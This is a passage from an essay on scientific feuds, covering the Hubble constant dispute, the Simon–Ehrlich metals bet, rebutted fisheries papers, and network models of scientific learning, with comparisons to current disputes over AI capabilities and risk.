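A better telescope did much to end the feud. From the ground, the atmosphere blurs images so much that astronomers can measure cepheids well only within a few megaparsecs. The Hubble Space Telescope, launched in 1990 and repaired in 1993, extended that distance about tenfold and the volume of space they could search a thousandfold. Before the launch, astronomers had no galaxy with measured cepheids that they could use to calibrate type Ia supernovae, exploding stars bright enough to be seen at enormous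 distances. *Final Results from the Hubble Space Telescope Key Project*, published by Freedman, Madore and colleagues in 2001, reported cepheid distances for 31 galaxies, which the team used to calibrate several other methods of measuring distance.

The team seems to have learnt from the quarrel. It assumed that every method of measuring distance had its own hidden error, so it used five and compared the results. Four gave values between 70 and 72, the fifth gave 82, and the combined value was 72 ± 8. Two groups within the team analysed each galaxy's images separately with different software, and compared their answers only at the end.

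The telescope didn't bring the old opponents into agreement. The committee that allocated observing time had given the supernova part of the plan to a team led by Sandage, which in 2000 reported 58 ± 6, close to the value Sandage and Tammann had reported since 1974. Freedman and colleagues reanalysed other groups' data, including data on some of the galaxies Sandage's team had observed, and got 71 from the same type of supernova.

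The astronomers who had argued for a high Hubble constant revised their estimates more than their opponents did. Aaronson led the Key Project until his death in 1987, and John Huchra and Jeremy Mould, who had worked with him on the high values, co-authored its 2001 estimate of 72. But most of the people who settled the question were newer to it and had fewer past claims to defend.

During the 1990s, the ages of stars also stopped being a reason to prefer a constant of 50. The Hipparcos satellite measured parallaxes more accurately, which increased the estimated distances to old star clusters and lowered the estimated age of their stars to 12 or 13 billion years. In 1998, two teams observing distant supernovae found that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which makes the universe older for any given value of the constant. Tully writes that the new model of the universe was compatible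 with any value then proposed.

### What the quarrel did to the stated errors

In the late 1950s Sandage reviewed the evidence and put the Hubble constant between 50 and 100, a range that contained the right answer. Twenty years later each of the two camps had a much narrower range that excluded it. If the true value is 70, Sandage and Tammann's results were off by about two to three times their quoted error, which should happen between once in 16 tries and once in 250.

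The Key Project used a far better instrument and still quoted a larger error, ±8, than they had. Its range includes both values that astronomers argue about today.

Someone who ignored the arguments and averaged 50 and 100 would have said 75. As with the Brier score, the camps' average squared error equals the squared error of their average plus the variance between them. Against a true value of 70, the camps' squared errors are 20² and 30², which average 650. The squared error of their average is 5², or 25, and the variance is 25², or 625. Nearly all of the typical astronomer's squared error therefore came from the split between the camps, and a reader who averaged them avoided that part.

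Splitting the difference can cancel errors that each side makes separately, but not errors they share. In the 1930s Edwin Hubble put the Hubble constant at about 530, and the physicist Arthur Eddington announced a value of 865, which he regarded "as definitive". Their average, about 700, is ten times too high. Astronomers had unknowingly treated two kinds of cepheid star as one, which made every galaxy beyond our own seem about half as far away as it was. Walter Baade cleared this up after wartime blackouts in Los Angeles darkened the sky enough for him to pick out individual stars in a neighbouring galaxy.

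It isn't clear that the feud made people overconfident. Tully thinks that most of the errors astronomers quoted in the last century, "and often the current one", were wildly optimistic. *Non-Gaussian Error Distribution of Hubble Constant Measurements* compared more than 400 published values with a later figure of 71 and concluded that the misses did not follow the bell curve expected from correctly stated errors. *Measurement of Hubble constant* (2015) applied a similar test to the Key Project's individual measurements. If the quoted errors had been right, the typical miss would have been the same size as the quoted error, but it was about 1.55 times as large. The Key Project team was trying to avoid the faults of the old quarrel, so much of the overconfidence probably comes from how hard it is to imagine one's own mistakes. The feud may have made the overconfidence worse by giving each camp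 a number to defend.

### The same constant today

Astronomers disagree about the Hubble constant again. Measurements using Cepheids and supernovae give 73.3 ± 1.0, while the Planck satellite's map of the cosmic microwave background, the faint glow left over from the early universe, gives 67.4 ± 0.5. The difference is about 8 per cent, whereas the old camps differed by a factor of two. But it is still about five times the combined error, √(1.0² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.1, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

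The old camps were both measuring distances to galaxies, so at least one of them had to be wrong. Today one side measures how fast nearby galaxies recede, and the other uses the standard model of cosmology to calculate the present expansion rate from observations of the early universe. Both could be right if the model is incomplete, and finding that out would be a major discovery. The current dispute therefore tests the standard model in a way that the old one over 50 or 100 didn't.

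Individual astronomers also move more freely between the two values. Wendy Freedman, who led the Key Project, surprised the field in 2020 when she used red giant stars instead of cepheids and got 69.6 ± 1.7, close to the early-universe figure. A later re-evaluation gave 71.5 ± 1.8. In 2025 more than 30 astronomers published *The Local Distance Network* (Casertano, Anand and colleagues), a "community consensus report" on the nearby measurement that aims for a precision of about 1 per cent.

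Tully, whose own method now gives a Hubble constant of about 75, sees some similarity between the current dispute and the old one. He objects to attempts to explain away the nearby measurements because they conflict with a favoured model, and thinks Sandage and Tammann did the same when they trusted the ages of stars. The comparison may be unfair, since the microwave background is much better evidence than the ages of stars were in 1980.

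### Five metals

Julian Simon, an economist, and Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968), also agreed on a number to settle their dispute. Ehrlich thought that growing populations would use up the world's resources, and Simon thought that people would find more or invent substitutes. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and calculated how much of each metal $200 would buy. According to the San Diego Union-Tribune, Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows adds that they corrected the prices for inflation.

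The bet set a date and a criterion for winning, and anyone with a list of metal prices could judge the result. The terms favored Ehrlich in one respect, because prices can't fall below zero. He could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent a cheque for $576.07, which means the basket had lost about 58 per cent of its value after inflation. He did not change his mind. Meadows quotes him as saying "The bet doesn't mean anything", and he compared Simon to a man who has jumped off the Empire State Building and reports on the way down that all is well so far. According to the Union-Tribune, the affair left Ehrlich bitter.

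Simon's supporters were dissatisfied too. *Paul Ehrlich*, a page of quotations, includes a complaint that most of Simon's publicity came from editorials that conceded the bet and then named a better measure he should have bet on, though Ehrlich would not bet again. According to Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski's *Luck or skill?* (2010), there was no rematch because the two men could not agree on terms. Both accounts are consistent with each man wanting the next bet to be about something else.

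According to the same complaint, almost anyone who made Simon's bet in the last two centuries would have won. Kiel and colleagues checked this against American government price records from 1900 to 2008. They imagined someone spending equal sums on the five metals in each year and looked at what the basket was later worth, adjusted for inflation.

| | 10-year bets | 25-year bets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of possible bets | 99 | 84 |
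| Ehrlich would have won | 61.6% | 59.5% |
| Ehrlich's average return | 12.8% | 15.0% |

The decade that the two men happened to choose was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich.

These figures are weaker than they look. The 99 ten-year bets overlap heavily, since the one that started in 1980 shares nine of its ten years with the one that started in 1981. The record contains only about ten separate decades. In an earlier check, which Kiel and colleagues cite, Simon would have won five of the ten decades in the twentieth century, and also a single bet on the whole century. Ehrlich's average return also depends on the end date. Kiel and colleagues' working paper, *Luck or Skill?* (2009), used data up to 2007 and put the average at 10.5 per cent. Including one more year added the bet from 1998 to 2008, Ehrlich's most profitable in the whole record, and raised the average to 12.8 per cent.

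Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet* reports that the data researcher Hannah Ritchie later followed metal prices up to 2022. Ehrlich would have won in some decades and Simon in others, but over the whole period prices ended up close to where they started. This fits Simon's view better than Ehrlich's, because the world's population grew about fivefold over those years, and Ehrlich expected that to make metals more expensive. But it doesn't show that technology reliably makes resources cheaper, which is the lesson people usually draw from the bet.

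Suppose Simon's theory gave a 60 per cent chance that prices would fall in a given decade and Ehrlich's gave 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they allow for booms, slumps and cartels, which can move prices a lot in ten years regardless of scarcity. Under the rule Christiano used for the olympiad bet, Simon's win gives log₂(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.58 bits, of evidence for his theory. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should afterwards trust Simon 1.5 times as much as Ehrlich.

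Audiences treated it as much stronger evidence than that. Kiel and colleagues found the story in most environmental economics textbooks and in opinion articles against environmental regulation, and say that some people take it as "concrete proof" that scarcity is not an important problem. A good story about two named opponents became far better known than its evidence justified. The losers of the AI bets mostly drew sensible conclusions, but far fewer people were watching them.

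### What happens to a paper after somebody rebuts it

Scientists more often attack each other's claims in print. In 2011, three fisheries researchers, Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn, studied whether this works by tracking citations to seven prominent fisheries papers from *Science* and *Nature* that other researchers had rebutted.

F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011) reports 2,982 citations of the seven original papers and 323 of their 24 rebuttals. Per year, an original got about 17 times as many citations as a rebuttal. Researchers went on citing the originals at the same rate after the rebuttals came out, and only about 5 per cent of the citations were critical, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On* (2011). A few papers cited a rebuttal as if it agreed with the original. Rebuttals in more specialised journals did better,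 perhaps because they averaged 7.2 pages, compared with 1.7 in *Science* and *Nature*.

Seven papers from one field is a small sample, and the researchers had a stake in the result. Hilborn had written three rebuttals of one of the seven papers, and Branch had written another. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen raised a more serious objection. In his field, people who accept a rebuttal stop citing the original, and then have no reason to cite the rebuttal. A citation count would miss them. If that were common, though, citations of the originals should have dropped, unless new readers citing them replaced those who had stopped.

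Citations are also a rough measure of belief, because people cite a paper for different reasons. *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper* (Branch, 2013) examined the most famous of the seven, a 2006 paper by Boris Worm and others. Worm's paper was mainly about how the loss of species harms the oceans, but its press release emphasised a projection that all the fish people now catch would collapse by 2048. Of 664 later papers that cited it, only 11 per cent mentioned the projection. Worm and his co-authors cited their own paper 55 times and mentioned 2048 once. The projection appeared in 28 per cent of the citing papers with a single author and 2 per cent of those with ten or more.

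Branch's explanation is that people who knew about the controversy avoided the claim, and that a long list of authors is more likely to include someone who knew. This is indirect evidence, since specialists may never have cared much about the projection. But it fits a more hopeful reading of the 2011 study. The rebuttals may have reached specialists without reducing the paper's citations, because they could keep citing it for its main point. Newspapers missed the correction, and in 2010, a year after Worm himself had helped revise the outlook, one was still reporting that people would eat fish stocks to extinction by 2050.

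Worm revised it with Hilborn. They met for a radio interview, decided that their public quarrel was helping nobody, and invited about 20 other scientists and dozens of students to compile new data with them. In their joint 2009 paper, they found that 63 per cent of the fisheries they assessed had fewer fish than would give the largest sustainable catch, which supported Worm's alarm. They also found that in 7 of 10 well-studied ecosystems people were by then fishing at or below a sustainable rate, which supported Hilborn's objection. Worm and Hilborn disagreed about the state of the world's fish, which they could check with data, whereas the two camps in the consciousness experiment were defending rival theories.

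### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck said that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim with data on 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research.

For each scientist who had died, the economists took the papers from the last five years of the scientist's life and used a search algorithm to collect other papers on the same subject, which gave them 3,076 narrow subfields. They matched these with 31,142 similar subfields in which the leading scientist had not died, and compared what happened to the two groups afterwards. The comparison matters because activity in most subfields rises and then declines whether or not a leading scientist dies.

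After a star scientist's death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the matched subfields, while papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6 per cent. The collaborators had been writing about 11 per cent of the papers, so total output rose by about 5 per cent, which might be due to chance.

Most of the new work came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They brought in newer ideas and seldom built on the star's work. The increase was largest, at about 38 per cent, for papers that ended up among the most cited 1 per cent. It was also larger when the dead scientist had been more eminent, at about 13 per cent for scientists with more citations than the median and 4 per cent for the rest.

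The stars had not been blocking anyone directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award federal grants, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a star in the star's own field.

This doesn't show that famous scientists hold back the truth. The newcomers mostly did not overturn what the star had said, and they wrote no more papers in total than before, so their extra papers in this subfield meant fewer in others. The study also covers star scientists in general, not specifically those in feuds. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply where research needs expensive equipment or takes place in industry, and frontier AI research has both features. In AI, Frank Rosenblatt's death in 1971 brought no rush of newcomers to perceptrons.

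### What AI shares with these cases

The scaling dispute and the dispute over catastrophe resemble different parts of this history.

| | Hubble constant | Simon and Ehrlich | What AI can do | Whether AI will cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A measurement both sides accept | Yes, once telescopes could see enough cepheids | Of prices, but not of scarcity | Of test scores, but not of what they mean | None |
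| Wait for a result | Decades | Ten years | Months | Decades, or never |
| Money at stake | Grants and telescope time | A small bet, and two reputations | Companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars | The same companies, and laws that could restrict them |
| Audience | Mostly astronomers | Students, columnists and voters | Anyone who uses AI or invests in it | The public and governments |

The dispute over AI's abilities is most like the one over metals. Marcus and his opponents disagree about what a model's score measures, but nobody seriously disputes the score itself, just as nobody disputed the price of tin. The check of the Riemann proof in Lean is the closest parallel to the space telescope, because it settled whether the proof was valid, though not what the proof shows about AI in general.

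AI researchers get feedback much faster than researchers in any of these sciences, but the question keeps changing as new models appear. Sandage's value from 1974 and Freedman's from 2001 are both estimates of the Hubble constant, so a reader can compare them. Readers can learn little about the next AI model from a list of the last one's mistakes. The faster feedback would help much only if somebody kept the test, or at least its difficulty, fixed.

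In Branch's fish papers, specialists seem to have dropped the claim about 2048, while people far from the subject went on repeating it. Most people who follow the AI feuds are also far from the subject, so someone who heard LeCun's 2022 prediction about the table and then stopped listening may still believe it.

The largest difference between this feud and those in AI is who owns the instrument. NASA and the European Space Agency ran the telescope, peer reviewers decided who could use it, and Sandage's team got time on it alongside its rivals. The Key Project put its data in a public archive, so anyone who doubted its figure of 72 could work from the same observations. AI companies own the models they make claims about and decide what outsiders can see, which is why Marcus could not tell from OpenAI's report how much its model had relied on Lean. A company that wanted to settle a question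 like this could copy the Key Project by giving its own staff and a team of critics the same unreleased model and the same questions, and having them compare answers only at the end.

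## When does a stubborn opponent help a group learn?

Allan Sandage defended a low Hubble constant for a quarter of a century. It is hard to tell from history whether this kind of stubbornness helps a science, because we can't see how the field would have developed without him. Philosophers have instead built simple mathematical models of scientific communities, in which they can make everyone more stubborn and see what happens. These models can suggest what to look for in a real feud, but they can't measure its effects because the scientists in them are imaginary.

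### Why some people should back the less likely theory

The phlogiston theory held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that the evidence favoured this theory by 51 to 49 until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier reversed the figures. If every chemist had backed the likelier theory, they would all have worked on phlogiston that morning and switched to Lavoisier's theory soon afterwards. Kitcher calls this a badly run community, because with the evidence so close, somebody should have been working on the other theory the whole time.

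He shows the cost with chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. They can use X-rays or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. If n chemists use a method, Kitcher supposes that its chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance with unlimited staff and k sets how quickly extra people help. If only one of the methods can work, the best number of chemists to put on X-rays, out of N, is

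n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.1, and the chance of success is 60 per cent for X-rays and 30 per cent for models. Under the formula, about 53 chemists work on X-rays and 47 on models, which gives the community an 89 per cent chance of success. If all 100 use X-rays, the chance is 60 per cent. Moving 47 of them to models barely lowers the X-ray method's chance and brings the model method close to its full 30 per cent.

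Chemists who only want a prize would also split up. If everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, some will switch to the less crowded method. In this example about two thirds would stay with X-rays, and the community would again have about an 89 per cent chance of success. A community can therefore do better when its members pursue a prize than when they all use the method they honestly think is best.

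How much a stubborn opponent helps a group learn depends on what they work on, whatever they say in public. Kitcher's example is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when calculations seemed to rule it out. By this standard, LeCun helps the field more by building an alternative to language models at AMI Labs than by calling them a dead end. Marcus mostly criticises, but he has run his own experiments and publishes model failures that others can check.

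A lone dissenter may achieve nothing if a method needs many people before it yields any results. Kitcher found that a large community can then get stuck on the favoured method, and that a laboratory director can free it by moving a whole team to the other one. AI looks like such a case, because training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing power. But Kitcher also assumes that everybody knows each method's chances, and the feuding AI researchers disagree about those chances.

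### Agreeing too soon

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, studied scientists who have to learn the chances as they go. Zollman (2007) adapted a model by two economists. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works half the time and that the new one works either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent of the time, but they don't know which. The new drug is in fact the better one.

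1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better.
2. Doctors who put this above 50 per cent prescribe the new drug, and the others prescribe the old one.
3. Each doctor treats 1,000 patients and shares the results with the colleagues she is connected to.
4. Everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Bayes' rule multiplies a doctor's odds that the new drug is better by (0.501 / 0.499) raised to the power of successes minus failures. Suppose a doctor is 55 per cent sure that the new drug is better and then sees 10,000 pooled results, with 4,950 successes and 5,050 failures. Her odds shrink by about a third, her belief falls to 45 per cent, and she goes back to the old drug. Even if the new drug is better, it will do this badly about one time in nine. Doctors learn nothing about the new drug from results with the old one, so if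 they all go back, nobody will discover the mistake.

Zollman compared groups in which every doctor shares results with all the others and groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor hears from only two others. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more often wrong, because an unlucky batch of results reached everyone at once. In the ring, some doctors didn't see those results and kept testing.

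Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with a wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the new drug worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1 per cent success rate, the fully connected group was right 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring was always right but took 1,977. Limiting communication helps only when the group is small, data are scarce and the two options are nearly equal. Even then, they prefer other remedies, such as stubborn researchers who keep testing both options, or a rule that nobody settles the question until there are enough data.

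By these criteria, a stubborn critic does little to help a group learn whether language models can do olympiad mathematics, because many people test them and the improvement since GPT-2 is obvious. It is much harder to know how an alternative would perform at the same scale. Language models' results provide little evidence about that, just as the old drug's results provided none about the new one, so somebody has to build the alternative to find out.

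A group can also agree too soon because its members hear only each other's conclusions. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) describes a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first three people all say "red", and you, the fourth, draw two blue and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out your draw, and the other announcements lean slightly towards red. So you say "red" too, as does everyone after you who reasons like this, and a long row of people may agree on the evidence of a few marbles.

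Groups in laboratory experiments mostly behave this way, but some participants ignored the others and announced what their own marbles suggested, which gave the people after them real information. A stubborn opponent helps in the same way by reporting his own evidence. If he only repeats his conclusion, he adds another announcement without new evidence. Following the crowd is even riskier when people misjudge what it thinks, as language researchers did in 2022 when they greatly overestimated their colleagues' belief in scaling.

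### How mistrust creates camps

The doctors in Zollman's model believe every report they receive. Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall studied what happens when scientists trust colleagues less the more they disagree with them. Their motivating example was the dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Doctors on both sides want to help patients, but one camp considers the other quacks, and the other suspects it of serving industry.

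O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, kept the choice between two options and added a formula for trust. When a colleague reports results E, the listener's confidence that the results are real is

P_f(E) = 1 − min(1, d·m) × (1 − P_i(E)).

Here P_i(E) is the probability she would have given such results beforehand, d is the distance between her belief and her colleague's, and m is a mistrust factor. She then updates by Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence. It averages the belief she would hold if the results were real and the belief she would hold if they weren't, weighted by her confidence in each. Combining the two formulas gives a simpler one, which holds while d·m is no more than 1:

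new belief = old belief + (1 − d·m) × (belief if she fully trusted the report − old belief).

So she moves only part of the way that the evidence would take her, and at d·m = 1 she doesn't move at all.

Suppose Jill thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new treatment is better than the old one. The old one works half the time, and the new one works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. A colleague reports seven successes in ten. If Jill fully trusted the report, she would multiply her odds by (0.6 / 0.4)⁴, or about 5, and her belief would rise to 68 per cent. With m = 2, her response depends on who is reporting:

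| Colleague's belief | d | d·m | Jill's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.22 | 0.44 | 52% |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 45% |
| 90% | 0.60 | 1.20, capped at 1 | 30%, unchanged |

The data are identical in all three cases, but only the barely convinced colleague persuades Jill to try the treatment herself. In a harsher version of the model, with no cap, Jill suspects that colleagues whose beliefs are far from hers are misleading her, so the report from the colleague at 90 per cent lowers her belief to 26 per cent.

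Camps form when these small differences build up. Suppose the colleague who starts at 60 per cent reports six successes in ten every time, exactly the treatment's true rate:

| Reports so far | Colleague | Jill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 77% | 38% |
| 2 | 88% | 42% |
| 3 | 94% | 43% |

The gap is now more than 50 points, so Jill ignores the next report and will ignore later ones as long as her colleague stays this confident. She wants the truth and has heard three accurate reports, yet she still prefers the worse treatment. If the first two reports had each been seven out of ten, her belief would have just passed 50 per cent. She would then have started testing the better treatment herself, and people in the model trust their own results completely.

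Stable camps are possible only when m is greater than 1. With m = 1.1, someone at 4 per cent ignores a colleague at 99 per cent. With m = 1 or less, nobody's influence falls to zero and the community always agrees eventually, though at m = 1 this takes two or three times as long as without mistrust. Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 50 per cent of runs ended in stable camps, 40 per cent in agreement on the better option and 10 per cent in agreement on the worse one. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the settings they chose. But the camps formed even though everybody saw everybody's results, and more mistrust left more people with the false belief.

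Some sources deserve mistrust, such as the committee that American tobacco companies set up in 1954 to study smoking, which O'Connor and Weatherall say selectively shared misleading results. They suggest becoming wary of sources whose results keep differing from most other people's, whatever those sources believe. A reader could apply this rule to both an AI company and its critics. In the dispute over Lyme disease, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral group to review the evidence, since each side might trust people whose views are closer to its own than its opponents' are.

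*Epistemic Factionalization* (2020) extends this kind of model by making trust depend on agreement about several topics at once, and opinions on those topics become strongly correlated. The famous AI opponents don't fit this pattern, since Marcus and LeCun agree that language models are limited but disagree about how dangerous AI is. Their followers may fit it better, which a survey on both topics could test.

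### Moderate and strong bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. In 2024, Nathan Gabriel and O'Connor modelled people with this bias who judge a report by its content, not its sender. *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor 2026) presents a simplified version. Each person accepts a report with probability λᵗ, where λ is the probability she would have given to the reported results and t is the strength of her bias. If λ is 0.1, she accepts the report 56 per cent of the time when t is 0.25, and 18 per cent of the time when t is 0.75.

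The more biased groups settled on the better option more often. People who already preferred it stuck with it after an unlucky run, so the group tested it for longer. But these groups also took longer to agree. Every unbiased group agreed within 10,000 rounds, whereas nearly 5 per cent of the most biased groups may still have disagreed after 30,000.

Part of the benefit probably comes from people ignoring most of their colleagues' reports. Each report covers 1,000 trials, and even the most likely single result has only about a 2.5 per cent chance. With t at 0.5, a person therefore rejects at least 84 per cent of her colleagues' reports, including those that match her expectations. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2024 study found similar results when people judged only which option a report favoured.

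The 2024 study also included a stronger bias, in which people discard any result that seems too unlikely. Some groups then never agreed, and fewer people ended up with true beliefs. Moderate and strong bias differ as mild and severe mistrust do in O'Connor and Weatherall's model. A stubborn person may improve the group's decision if they can still be persuaded a little, but may split the group permanently if they can't be persuaded at all.

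*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many arrangements help teams by keeping different solutions in play while the team decides. But this may not require stubborn beliefs. According to *The Mix Matters*, meeting opponents halfway harms a community's research only if everyone then pursues the hypothesis they think most likely. Researchers who are willing to explore can concede that their opponents are probably right and go on testing the alternative. A field may therefore gain more from people who will test unlikely ideas than from people who refuse to admit that their ideas are unlikely.

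*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) revisits the dispute between phlogiston and oxygen. Its simulated chemists can consider both theories at once and give each a probability. The theories predict that a burning substance takes up the same amount of gas, but they differ on whether the solid gains or loses mass. Eight chemists measured gas and eight measured mass. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen, the correct theory.

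AI opponents mostly accept the same test scores, so it would help if they also said how probable they thought each other's theories were. But sharing these estimates could also spread mistakes. The gas group relied on the mass group's judgement, so if the mass group had been confidently wrong, Hallgren and colleagues' sharing rule would have passed on its mistake, much as the announcements did with the marbles.

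### Audiences and employers

Simulated scientists care only about finding the better option, but researchers with large followings may also want to keep their followers. *Bad polarization in structurally cohesive communities* (2025) models people who compete for social support, some of whom adopt beliefs that the evidence doesn't favour. These people are always a minority, because a member of a small camp can attract more support than she would get by joining the majority. This pattern is more common in highly connected communities. Competition for support would give a well-known dissenter a reason to keep dissenting after the evidence had turned against her view, but the model doesn't show that any particular dissenter does so.

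The simulated scientists also share all their results honestly, which AI companies don't have to do. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, modelled two ways an industry can distort research. It can steer scientists towards experiments that will teach them little, or do its own research in private and publish only the misleading results. Schöppl concludes that industry influence is a plausible threat even under very optimistic assumptions. An AI company could make selective reporting easier to spot by publishing how many problems its model attempted as well as how many it solved.

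Employers can also help a field divide its work. The rivalry between LeCun's company and Amodei's keeps work going on both language models and an alternative, much as the prize kept Kitcher's chemists working on both methods. It also gives both companies a reason to withhold unflattering results.

The drugs in Zollman's model have fixed success rates, whereas AI methods improve as people work on them. A method's failure in 2018 is therefore weak evidence about how well it would work today, which makes it riskier to abandon an approach early. Marcus and his opponents also often disagree about what counts as understanding, whereas the doctors in the model agree about what counts as a cure. The models fit the dispute over extinction worst, because nobody can run repeated trials to see how often a catastrophe occurs.

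### Sorting real feuds

| | More likely to help | More likely to harm |
|---|---|---|
| What the opponents do | Build or test rival approaches | Repeat their verdicts |
| How they treat the other side's evidence | Move at least a little | Ignore it because of who produced it |
| State of the evidence | Scarce, with the rivals close together | Plentiful and clear |

Marcus accepted the Riemann proof and agreed that Alexander had won the bet about pictures, so his opponents' evidence still changes his mind. The people who trusted a stranger's word over the Lean checks were closer to Jill at 43 per cent. Lean checks weaken the mechanism that creates camps, because anyone can run them without trusting Anthropic.

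Rosenstock and colleagues describe these models as "how-potentially" stories, which identify things that might happen in real communities and deserve investigation. O'Connor and Weatherall chose their values of m rather than measuring them in real scientists. Someone could measure m in AI researchers by asking each of them how likely some claim is, then showing them all the same new result, telling half that it came from a well-known opponent and the rest nothing about its source. Suppose the researchers told about the opponent change their beliefs only half as much as the others, and their beliefs were on average 40 percentage points from the opponent's. Then d·m is 0.5 and m is 1.25, which is high enough for stable camps to form.
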